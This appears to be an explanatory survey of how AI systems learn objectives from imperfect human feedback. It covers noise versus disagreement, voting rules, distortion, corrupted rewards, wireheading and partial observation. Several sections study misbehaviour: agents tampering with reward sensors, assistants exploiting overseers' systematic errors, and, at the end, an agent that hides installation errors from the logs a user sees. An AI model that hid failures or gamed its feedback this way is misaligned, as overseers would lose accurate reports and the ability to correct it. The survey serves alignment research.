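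The advantage depends on the Boltzmann model. If every overseer has a fixed error rate below 1/2, the more accurate one is always at least as informative. For example, a system could reverse a random one in six answers from an overseer who errs 5% of the time, and the answers would be just like those from an overseer who errs 20% of the time, so the second overseer can't provide anything that the first doesn't. Even under the Boltzmann model, an overseer can be too noisy to help. Freedman and colleagues suggest that their recommender should sometimes ask the second professor, because his mistakes reveal how far apart two types of paper are. But the recommender would need about 100,000 of his answers to distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 8 with a 5% risk of error.

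### Error or disagreement

All these methods treat persistent disagreement as unreliability. Suppose two supervisors have objective A, a third has objective B, and none of them ever errs. If A and B imply different verdicts on half the drafts, the third supervisor agrees with each colleague half the time. Her error rate is then estimated from agreement rates as 50%, and the assistant ignores her. Freedman and colleagues similarly warn that if estimates of rationality are biased against people of a certain education or cultural background, the system may rarely ask them and miss their perspectives.

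When verdicts are anonymous, error and disagreement can look identical. Suppose that, on drafts that distinguish objective A from objective B, 70% of verdicts favour A and 30% favour B. All the supervisors could hold A and err 30% of the time, or 70% could hold A and 30% hold B, with nobody erring. If the assistant has only one verdict from each supervisor, adding more supervisors will not help, because both explanations predict the same 70%.

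Drafts on which A and B agree may not show which explanation is right. If every supervisor has a 30% chance of erring on any draft, supervisors will reject 30% of the replies that are both accurate and pleasing, whereas supervisors who never err will accept them all. But people may well make fewer mistakes on replies that are good in every way, and then a high acceptance rate for these replies would fit both explanations.

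Four explanations all predict that 70% of single verdicts favour A, so a second verdict from each supervisor is more informative. The table shows how often a supervisor's two verdicts, on drafts that distinguish the objectives, would favour the same objective under each explanation.

| Explanation | Both favour A | One favours each | Both favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hold A and err 30% of the time | 49% | 42% | 9% |
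| 70% hold A, 30% hold B, no errors | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 75% hold A, 25% hold B, all err 10% of the time | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| All hold A, half err 10% and half 50% of the time | 53% | 34% | 13% |

If even one overseer favours A once and B once, that rules out the second explanation. If the first explanation is true, the chance that all nine overseers favour the same option both times is less than 1%.

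Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result for people who choose between two options. They measure persistent disagreement as the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person gives two different answers to the same question. In the table, two supervisors disagree 42% of the time under every explanation. The same supervisor disagrees with herself 42%, 0%, 18% or 34% of the time, depending on the explanation, so the differences are 0, 42, 24 and 8 percentage points.

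The 8 points in the last row come from unequal reliability, although everyone holds A. A positive difference therefore shows only that the supervisors differ in some lasting way. With ten or twenty verdicts from each supervisor, the assistant could tell a careless one, who favours A about half the time, from one who holds B and nearly always favours B. But it could not tell a supervisor who holds B from one who holds A and mistakes a pleasing tone for accuracy, however many verdicts of this kind it had. Saravanan and colleagues likewise don't claim that every lasting disagreement reflects a real difference in values.

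Each supervisor's two verdicts should be on different drafts of the same kind. If all the supervisors recognised a repeated draft and stuck to their first verdict, random error would produce the same result as a split, with 70% of pairs matching on one verdict and 30% matching on the other.

Saravanan and colleagues consider a third explanation, in which people have no preference but the form makes them pick an option. If answers divide 50/50, everyone may be guessing, half may firmly prefer each option, or nobody may care. Any test that uses only anonymous answers to tell two of these cases apart must fail at least half the time in one of them. The cases call for different responses, such as averaging out the noise in the first, offering personalised answers in the second and asking a better question in the third. To separate all three, a developer needs to let people abstain, which shows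 how many have no preference, and to repeat questions, which shows whether disagreement persists.

On their scale, persistent disagreement runs from 0 to 1, and the second explanation in the table scores 0.84. Their bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, an estimate within 0.2 of the true value if 877 people answer the same question twice and 3,506 answer it once. Such repeated answers are rare. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) notes that LM Arena, a website where users compare answers from language models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and a user's votes may concern unrelated prompts.

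*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much the gap between two answers' rewards varies across users. M-estimators fit parameters by minimising an average loss over the data, and they include maximum likelihood and most standard training methods.

### The objective that a pooled learner adopts

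An assistant that assumes a single objective with random errors will side with the majority. In the 70/30 split, 100 verdicts on drafts that distinguish A from B give A a lead of about 40. With an estimated error rate of 30%, the odds of A over B are then about 500 trillion to 1. The assistant is almost certain that its overseers hold A, although 30% of them do not, so it has no reason to make an accurate reply pleasant as well.

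If the assistant instead estimates what share of supervisors would accept each draft, it will choose an accurate, pleasing reply that everyone accepts over an accurate, displeasing one that 70% accept. This works like *approval voting*, in which voters approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. Pooling verdicts can lead to a compromise if one exists, provided the assistant doesn't try to explain the verdicts with a single objective.

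Acceptance shares may still hide how much each person has at stake. Suppose 100 supervisors judge replies about a food product. An allergy warning is a slight nuisance for 51 of them, whose customers have no allergies. The other 49 have customers who could fall ill without it. The supervisors would score three drafts as follows.

| Draft | Score from the 51 | Score from the 49 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
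| Plain reply | 1.0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Reply with a warning | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Clumsy reply that repeats the warning | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The reply with a warning is much better on average. If supervisors accept anything that scores at least 0.8, it is also accepted more often, by 100% to 51%. But if their pass mark is 0.95, the plain reply is accepted more often, by 51% to 49%. The verdicts therefore reflect the unequal stakes only if the pass mark happens to be at a suitable level.

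Comparisons between the two better drafts also favour the plain reply by 51 to 49. If the 51 supervisors, who hardly care about the difference, chose the warning by mistake just 2% of the time, the plain reply's share would fall slightly below 50% and the result would reverse.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two drafts, the result depends on which drafts the supervisors compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a system learns one score per answer from the pooled comparisons of people who differ. In the paper, *hidden context* means anything that affects people's choices but that the system does not observe, such as who is choosing, what standard they apply or what mood they are in.

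The usual method fits a Boltzmann model to the comparisons. If data is unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, this method provably ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the probability that an answer wins against a randomly chosen alternative. This corresponds to a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives them points for their positions.

In the allergy example, the plain reply beats each alternative 51% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.51. The reply with a warning beats the plain reply 49% of the time and the clumsy reply 100% of the time, so its count is the average, 0.745. The clumsy reply scores 0.245. The learner therefore ranks the reply with a warning first, but without the clumsy reply it would have ranked the plain reply first. A majority prefers the plain reply to each of the other two, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*. The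 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to choose the Condorcet winner as a known fault of the Borda rule.

The warning also has the higher average score, but only because of the particular scores in this example. Suppose the stakes are reversed, and the 51 score the plain reply 1, the warning 0.1 and the clumsy reply 0, while the 49 score them 0.9, 1 and 0.95. Everyone ranks the drafts as before, so the comparisons and the Borda counts are the same, but the plain reply now averages 0.95 and the warning only 0.54. No algorithm given only the comparisons can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, any deterministic algorithm will sometimes fail to recover the order of the averages.

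A numerical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how large the error can be. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Each option a below 0.8 is always worth a, while each option a from 0.8 upwards is worth either 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss. The average value is a in both ranges, so 1 is the best option. But the Borda count is a + 0.1 in the lower range and only a/2 + 0.05 in the upper one. Option 1 therefore has the same count as option 0.45, and the learner prefers options just below 0.8. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a neural network on comparisons between these options, its scores closely followed the Borda count. Hadfield-Menell (2023) also presented the example in a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*.

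The learned order matches the order by average if hidden context causes deviations from each option's average that are independent, follow the same distribution for all options, and can differ by small amounts. Ordinary random error in judging quality may meet this condition. The condition fails when a particular kind of answer matters far more to one group than to others.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. The 51 supervisors who like the plain reply can make it win by claiming to prefer the clumsy reply to the one with a warning. The Borda counts then become 0.51 for the plain reply, 0.50 for the clumsy one and 0.49 for the one with a warning. A system that assumes the comparisons are honest would learn that a clumsy warning is better than a clear one.

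### How much average value a system can lose

*Distortion* measures how much average utility a system loses by learning from comparisons instead of scores. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the system achieves. In the allergy example, a system that chooses the plain reply achieves 0.51 when 0.95 is possible, a ratio of about 1.9.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to methods for training language models. It assumes that each person follows the Boltzmann model with the same β but has their own utilities. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is about β/2 when β is large. At β = 20, the system might achieve only a tenth of the best possible average utility. This minimum rises with β because people who rarely make mistakes reveal less about how strongly they feel.

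Nash learning from human feedback is one method that reaches this limit. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse in the paper's results. The paper's measure compares the system only with alternatives that stay about as close to the original model as it does, because otherwise a method that changed nothing could look perfect.

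Aiyer and Shao ask how far repeated questions can reduce the problem. Suppose 60% of supervisors score a plain reply 0.3 higher than one with a warning, and 40% score it 0.5 lower. The reply with the warning therefore scores 0.02 higher on average. But if β is 4, the plain reply wins 50.9% of single comparisons. A system that asks each supervisor only once will choose the wrong reply, however many supervisors it asks.

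If each supervisor compares similar pairs d times and picks the plain reply W times, the system can estimate how much better she thinks it is as

(H_W − H_{d−W}) / β

where H_k is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H₀ is 0. With one comparison, the estimate can only be 1/β or −1/β, so its average reflects nothing but the share of wins. With more comparisons, the average estimate approaches the true gap at an exponential rate. In the example, it has the right sign from the sixth comparison onwards, as long as there are enough supervisors to average out chance.

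Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of comparisons needed per person and task grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages, and that no method can do better. A more obvious method estimates each person's gap by maximum likelihood and caps it at the largest possible value, but it can need about 1/Δ² comparisons. The cap cuts off overestimates of large gaps but leaves underestimates, so the errors don't cancel. A randomised version of the log(1/Δ) method needs only a constant number of comparisons per person on average.

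These results assume that people make mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, with a known β that is the same for everyone. If the 40% made fewer mistakes than the rest, the system would overestimate how much they care. The results also assume that one person's 0.5 means as much as another's, which comparisons cannot establish.

### When no ranking satisfies everyone

Combining people's rankings can be difficult even if the system knows each ranking perfectly. Suppose one supervisor ranks three drafts X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every set of individual rankings into a collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences and in which the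 order of two options never depends on how people rank a third. The Borda count breaks the last condition, as the clumsy draft showed.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that Arrow's theorem may not be the main obstacle for AI systems. The theorem assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can't be compared, and Eckersley associates it with the need to give voters a reason to be honest. An AI system may face neither constraint. The results on Borda counts and distortion cast doubt on this, because a system that learns from comparisons has trouble measuring the strength of preferences, and its annotators can gain by misreporting theirs.

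Eckersley is more worried about conflicts between principles that one person may hold at once. He draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about ranking populations by people's welfare. One concerns four conditions that each look reasonable alone. A population of 1,000 very happy people, each with a welfare of 100, can illustrate them.

- Raising everyone to 101 and adding many people with lives barely worth living, at 1, does not make things worse.
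- If there are enough of these extra people, sharing welfare equally, so that everyone has 2, is at least as good.
- Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better.
- The original 1,000 people at 100 are at least as good as any population whose welfare is as low as 3.

The first three steps imply that the large population at 3 is better than the original one, and the fourth implies that it is not. An overseer who approves each change in turn would therefore give verdicts that fit no consistent ranking, without making a mistake or disagreeing with anyone else. Such a cycle can arise when an overseer judges proposed changes, but not when they judge single outcomes against a fixed pass mark.

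Eckersley argues that learning an objective from people instead of writing one down does not avoid the problem. The same tension will appear in people's choices, and any system that turns them into a complete ranking has to violate one of the conditions. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should remain uncertain about their objectives. If such a system spreads its probability over several complete rankings, each ranking still violates at least one of the n conditions in a circle, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must then be 1/n or more, which is 25% for the four conditions above.

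### Acting for people who disagree

Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system could take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next action's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This suits a system that assigns 70% probability to all its overseers having objective A, because further verdicts may settle the question. But if 70% of them are already known to have objective A and 30% objective B, asking the same people again will not change the split, and the system needs a way to choose an action despite the disagreement.

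Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Their method, distributional preference learning, fits either an average and a variance or a probability for each of several possible scores. The range represents differences between contexts, not a lack of data, so it does not shrink to a single score as data accumulate. They recommend that developers examine the answers with wide ranges before releasing a system.

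The researchers tested the method on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. An ordinary model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model that learned a probability for each score initially did so for 32%. The researchers then ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their scores, so that an answer had to do well even by the least favourable standard. This reduced the rate to 13%, and the model still picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

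The method has no record of which annotator or instruction lay behind each choice, so the limits on anonymous data still apply. It assumes that the scores of the two answers vary independently. It also treats random error as hidden context, so an answer may get a wide range of scores because people disagree about it or because they find it hard to judge.

Ranking by a low percentile also protects the people who would be worst off. In the original allergy example, the plain reply scores 0 for 49% of supervisors, while the lowest score for the warning is 0.9, so the system sends the warning. But the same rule can let a small group decide the reply. If 2% of supervisors score everything except a refusal at 0, the 1st percentile score of every other reply is 0 and the system refuses. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be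 dangerous.

Another response is to explicitly choose a rule for combining preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of learning from preferences contains such a rule, even if its designers didn't intend one. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the two versions of the allergy example.

| Rule | Winner if the 49 have more at stake | Winner if the 51 have more at stake |
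|---|---|---|
| Majority in each pair | plain reply | plain reply |
| Borda count | warning | warning |
| Acceptance share, pass mark 0.95 | plain reply | plain reply |
| Acceptance share, pass mark 0.8 | warning | plain reply |
| Highest average score | warning | plain reply |
| Highest score for the worst-off group | warning | plain reply |

The first two rules need only rankings, so they cannot account for changes in the stakes. The last two can, but they need scores that mean the same thing for different people. Overseers who know that their scores count directly also have a reason to exaggerate them.

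An explicit rule still has to specify who counts as an overseer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the company collected equal numbers of answers from high-income and low-income customers, the chatbot could learn to include it with the same training method.

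## Errors concentrated in some situations

An overseer can be reliable overall and still misjudge one kind of proposal. Suppose the supervisor wants accuracy (A) but knows little about warranties, so when a customer asks about one, she tends to prefer a pleasing reply to an accurate one. These errors are systematic, so more verdicts do not cancel them out. If she picks the accurate reply in only 40 of 100 such comparisons, an assistant that assumes a random error rate of 40% reaches odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favour of pleasing the customer (B).

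In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) modelled this problem with two possible worlds that differ only in the affected situations. In the warranty example, the supervisor holds A in one world and B in the other. She compares an accurate but displeasing reply with a pleasing but inaccurate one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of situations in which feedback is biased | 0.1 |
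| γ | In these situations, the better reply is worth 1/2 + γ and the other 1/2 − γ | 0.2 |
| ε | In these situations, the overseer picks the better reply with probability 1/2 − ε | 0.1 |
| Q | Number of comparisons the system may request | varies |

In all other situations, both replies are worth 1/2 and the overseer picks at random. An overseer who holds A prefers the accurate reply to a warranty question 40% of the time, while one who holds B prefers it 60% of the time. An assistant that always sends the worse reply to warranty questions loses 2γ on each of them, an average of 2αγ, or 0.04, per message.

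### The two-point argument

Gaikwad's proof uses Le Cam's two-point method, which compares two worlds that require different actions but produce similar feedback. A system that can't tell these worlds apart must do badly in at least one.

Only verdicts on warranty questions carry information about which world is real, and about αQ of the verdicts concern warranties. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much each of these verdicts helps to separate the worlds. For probabilities of 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, it is about 8ε² when ε is small. The information from independent verdicts adds up, so the total is about 8αQε². A standard inequality then implies that any method picks the wrong world with probability at least (1/4) exp(−8αQε²) in one of the two. Each wrong choice costs 2αγ, so the expected loss in that world is at least about

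(αγ/2) exp(−8αQε²)

Gaikwad's derivation has 1/2 where the inequality supports only 1/4, but this does not affect how the bound depends on Q.

An earlier version of the paper summarises the result as a loss of at least γ/5 whenever 8αQε² is below some constant. This cannot hold for every α, because if α is 0.01, even an assistant that always chooses wrongly loses only 0.02γ. The proof of the γ/5 figure works only if α is above 1/5, that is, if the overseer's bias affects more than a fifth of all situations. The paper presents the result as a warning about rare situations, but the rarer they are, the less errors in them can add to the assistant's average loss.

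### Exponentially many queries, or an exponentially shrinking gap?

In the abstract of the latest version, Gaikwad concludes that any learning algorithm needs exp(nαε²) samples to distinguish the two worlds. The proof shows something different. The number of queries appears in the exponent with a minus sign, so the guaranteed loss shrinks exponentially as queries accumulate. To push the bound on the probability of error down to δ, the system needs at least about

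ln(1/(4δ)) / (8αε²)

queries. This number grows in proportion to 1/α and 1/ε², and only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In the example, it is about 400 for δ = 1%.

The 400 verdicts are only a lower bound, but a simple method shows that the assistant doesn't need exponentially many. The assistant asks about random messages and counts how often the supervisor prefers the accurate reply. The share is 49% if she holds A and 51% if she holds B. Both are close to 50% because her verdicts on the 90% of messages that aren't warranty questions are coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 verdicts are enough to tell A from B with 99% confidence. If warranty questions were half as common, the assistant would need four times as many verdicts.

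The assistant has to read the count in reverse, because a share below 50% means she holds A. It can do this because the model fixes the direction of the bias, so a larger ε makes the problem easier.

### What a flag adds

Gaikwad proposes a *calibration oracle* that identifies whether a situation is affected. With it, the assistant can ignore everything except warranty questions. It then needs 231 verdicts for 99% confidence, which it can collect from about 2,300 messages. Counting over all messages would take 100 times as many verdicts.

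The abstract gives the number of queries with the oracle as O(1/(αε²)). The lower bound without the oracle has the same dependence on α and ε, so the two results do not prove that the flag reduces the number of queries by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. A system that could ask about the same message repeatedly might not need a flag. Verdicts on a warranty question would split 40/60, while those on any other message would split 50/50, so the assistant could search for messages on which the supervisor leans one way.

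The earlier version states the oracle result as C ln(2/δ) / (α(γ − ε)²) queries for a constant C and γ > ε. Its proof assumes that feedback in the flagged situations understates the better action's advantage but still favours that action on average. In the lower bound, comparisons favour the worse action, so the proposed algorithm, which treats the feedback as accurate, would choose that action if it used them.

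If verdicts on warranty questions are coin tosses, ε is 0 and the exponential stays at 1 however large Q becomes. The assistant can only guess, so its expected loss in at least one world is αγ or more. A flag does not help, because the verdicts it marks carry no information about what the overseers want.

Learning is also impossible if the direction of the bias is unknown, because the 40/60 split then fits both A and B, even with a flag. But the company can use the flag to see that it should send warranty questions to someone else. Gaikwad suggests several ways to build a flag, including statistical tests for unusual feedback and letting people abstain or escalate when they don't trust their own judgement.

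### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the same ambiguity for agents that move between states and try to collect reward. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, calculated from the true one by a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

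Their *no-free-lunch theorem* covers the case where any true rewards and any corruption are possible. For each such world, there is another where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption differs so that the agent observes exactly the same things. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, if the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes, the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one.

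Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that some states are known to be safe from corruption and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that at least half the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2.

An agent that uses Bayes' rule to infer the true rewards can still do badly even if it knows how few states are corrupt, when it can't find out which ones they are. After visiting every state, the agent usually ranks one highest. The same observations could come from a world where that state is actually the worst and the state that looked worst is actually the best, and only those two states need to be corrupt. In this constructed case, the agent's average loss per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that limit is 0.99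 out of a possible 1. This is a worst case over the allowed worlds, and the agent might do well in most of them.

### Feedback from outside the situation

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state displays a high reward, the agent therefore never gets evidence that contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* when the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in a different state. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

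Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts what the agent observes there. If the agent hears in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, both values must be correct, since otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent observes each state's reward only in that state. If it observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1.

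If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, correct observations outnumber corrupt ones, so a majority vote gives the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with such feedback for every state learns all the rewards in finite expected time. The Bayesian agent's average regret then shrinks to zero.

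This guarantee requires the corruption to depend on where the agent is when it receives feedback, not on what the feedback is about. The shower robot meets this condition, because water in its sensor does not affect a conversation in the kitchen. The warranty example does not meet it. If the supervisor misjudges warranty replies because she doesn't know the law, she will misjudge them wherever she is, and so will colleagues with the same training. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions. The majority argument would work here only if most of the people who judge warranty replies were right about them, or if one of them were a lawyer the company could trust.

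### A consistency check on the system's own actions

Some errors arise because the system changes the feedback itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) addresses an extreme form, *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its reward sensor. The paper's agent treats reward as evidence about the intended objective, but this alone does not remove the incentive to tamper.

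In one of their examples, a chess agent considers two candidate objectives. Losing is worth −1 under the first, which has probability 2/3, and +1 under the second. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show 1. Only the second objective gives a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent would then be certain that the second objective is correct and value the loss at 1. It therefore prefers this plan to the neutral position.

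Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two probabilities for each possible reward: the probability, as predicted by the agent, that its sensor will show that reward in a state, and the probability that the intended objective gives that reward there, according to the agent's current beliefs about the candidates. Their *consistency assumption* is that the two agree in every state where the sensor is intact. The agent may take an action only if they agree in every state the action could lead to. If the agent loses and tampers with its sensor, it is certain it will see a 1, but it assigns a probability of only 1/3 to the intended objective giving a reward of 1, so the rule forbids this. Losing with an intact sensor is permitted, but its expected value is −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

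Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this rule, the agent values each action by its expected effect on the world, according to its current beliefs about the objective. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it gains nothing by choosing actions that steer its beliefs. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state with a tampered sensor that displayed the maximum reward. The constrained agent did not, and under most settings it could choose only states with intact sensors.

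The designer has to give the agent beliefs that satisfy the assumption. Everitt and Hutter suggest extracting them from a few states known to be free of tampering, and two such states were enough for the ten candidate objectives in their simulation. The method therefore needs some trusted feedback, like the safe states in the later paper. It also covers only a single action and reward, and assumes that the sensor works unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The overseer in this model never misjudges anything. If a supervisor already favours pleasing replies about warranties, an assistant can exploit her mistake without tampering, and the rule gives no protection if the assistant's beliefs about her objective contain the same mistake.

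### How search finds rare errors

Most of the proposals an overseer accepts can be bad even if she is nearly always right. Suppose she judges 100 good proposals and 99,900 bad ones, and errs on 1% of each. She accepts 99 good proposals and 999 bad ones, so about 91% of the proposals she accepts are bad.

A system that writes drafts until one passes will need about 91 attempts on average, and the draft that passes has a 91% chance of being bad. This can happen even if the system doesn't understand the overseer's weaknesses or intend to exploit them, because mistaken acceptances are about ten times as common as correct ones.

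If the overseer's errors are random, a second independent verdict on each accepted draft reduces the share of accepted drafts that are bad from 91% to about 9%. If her errors are systematic, she accepts the same bad drafts again and the share doesn't change. To get the share below 10% with a single verdict, she would have to err on fewer than about 1 draft in 9,000.

Training can have a similar effect. Gaikwad describes it as multiplying the probability of each reply x by exp(λf(x)) and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. Here f(x) is the reply's score and λ is the strength of optimisation. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 scores one point more than all the others because the overseer misjudges it. Training raises the share of such replies in the output from 0.1% to 13% at λ = 5 and to 96% at λ = 10.

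Testing the untrained system on 1,000 random replies would find none of the overrated ones 37% of the time. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* reaches the related conclusion that in large task spaces, a finite sample systematically covers too few of the rare states with high losses.

One defence is to optimise less. Everitt and colleagues analyse a *quantilising* agent, which picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, rather than seeking the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and their other assumptions hold, the agent's average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. They tested it in a small grid world where one tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning algorithm earned an average true reward of 0.01, while a quantilising agent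 with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77. With only one good tile, that quantilising agent earned 0.05.

Choosing at random among options that look good works only if many of them are actually good. When 91% of accepted proposals are bad, a random choice among them is bad 91% of the time.

### Comparing proposals and checking them first

Overseers are often inconsistent because they have to judge each proposal on its own. Suppose the supervisor predicts how satisfied a customer will be with each of two similar drafts, and each estimate has a typical error of 10 points. If one draft is truly better by 2 points, she ranks them correctly 56% of the time. If she compares them side by side and her typical error on the difference is 2 points, she is right 84% of the time.

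Developers can train the system on such comparisons. Two copies of the system each propose a draft, and the overseer judges how much better one is than the other. The copy with the better draft gains that amount, and the other loses it. At the equilibrium of this game, neither copy can find a draft that she would clearly prefer to what the other proposes. This is a sensible guarantee even if her preferences are circular, as long as she is right in clear cases. She must still guess what would have happened with the draft that the company did not send, which adds noise.

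Comparing replies does not remove an error that favours one side. The supervisor prefers the pleasing reply to a warranty question 60% of the time, so in equilibrium both copies write pleasing replies.

Rare, high-stakes situations are also hard to learn because the system sees few examples of them. Suppose safety recalls come up in 1 message in 1,000. A developer can include them in 1 training message in 10 and divide their rewards by 100, which gives the system more practice while keeping their total weight the same. But someone has to recognise these messages in advance and judge them correctly. If the overseer misjudges recalls, the extra practice makes the system learn her mistake sooner.

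The overseer can also inspect a proposal before the system carries it out. This catches mistakes she recognises, and access to the system's reasoning may help her find others. But that reasoning may contain nothing suspicious. If confident-sounding replies scored higher because they hid errors, training may have produced a confident style without the system ever planning to mislead anyone.

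## Overseers who see only part of what happened

Even a careful overseer will approve mistakes she cannot see. Suppose the supervisor wants accuracy (A) and never misreads a draft, but sees only the draft, while the assistant also sees the customer's order record. In 4% of drafts, the only fault is one she would need the record to catch, such as a wrong delivery date. She accepts these drafts along with the accurate ones.

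Under a fourth candidate, D, a reply is good if it looks accurate to the overseer. A and D imply the same verdict on 96% of drafts, and her verdicts on the other 4% all fit D. An assistant that eliminates any candidate a verdict contradicts drops A after the first of these verdicts. An assistant that assumes a random error rate of 5% multiplies the odds of D over A by 19 with each one.

| Drafts judged | Drafts with a hidden error | Odds of D over A |
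|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 361 to 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 130,000 to 1 |
| 200 | 8 | 17 billion to 1 |

More data therefore makes the assistant more certain of the wrong objective. Even if A started out a million times as probable as D, D would be about 17,000 times as probable as A after 200 drafts. Estimating the error rate from the verdicts doesn't help, because D conflicts with none of them, so the estimate is zero.

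The problem arises because the assistant has information that the supervisor lacks. Without the order record, the assistant would take the wrong dates for correct ones, and A and D would fit her verdicts equally well. Once it has adopted D, it has reason to consult the record only to make a reply more convincing. It will send her a false reply if that looks right to her and the true one looks doubtful.

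*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case, from 2017, in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour because they believed the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which people with limited time or expertise overrated language models' answers and programs.

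### Judging from a log

The supervisor's verdicts fit A perfectly well if the assistant takes into account what she could see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a model of this. A system passes through a sequence of states s, whose true value to the overseer is the *return*, G(s). She sees only observations o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each sequence in light of what she saw. She therefore values the observations at

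(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

When the overseer compares two sets of observations, her choices follow the Boltzmann model, with these values in place of the true returns. The same approach works for accept or reject verdicts if a fixed pass mark replaces the second option.

A standard learner assumes that she saw everything. If each sequence always produces the same observations, O(s), the learner infers the following function, up to an additive constant:

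G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

G_obs is how good the sequence looks to the overseer, so it is a graded version of D. Training maximises the average of G_obs, J_obs, instead of the average true return, J. The two averages would be equal if the overseer knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, because she could then work out its average performance without watching it. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

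Their main example is an agent that installs software by typing commands. It first installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. The user sees only a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it by adding "2> /dev/null" to a command. If the CUDA installation fails and the error appears in the log, the user scores the log at −4, which is 1 for the driver and −5 for the error. If the installation fails but the error message was discarded, the log shows only the driver and she scores it at 1.

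Whether the agent benefits from hiding errors depends on how suspicious the overseer is. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, she assigns probability p_hide to a hidden failure and the remaining probability to the agent not having tried to install it. Suppose installing CUDA succeeds half the time. Not counting the driver, a success is worth 7, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0.

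| Action | True average value | Apparent value if p_hide is 50% | Apparent value if p_hide is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with errors visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install with errors hidden | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |

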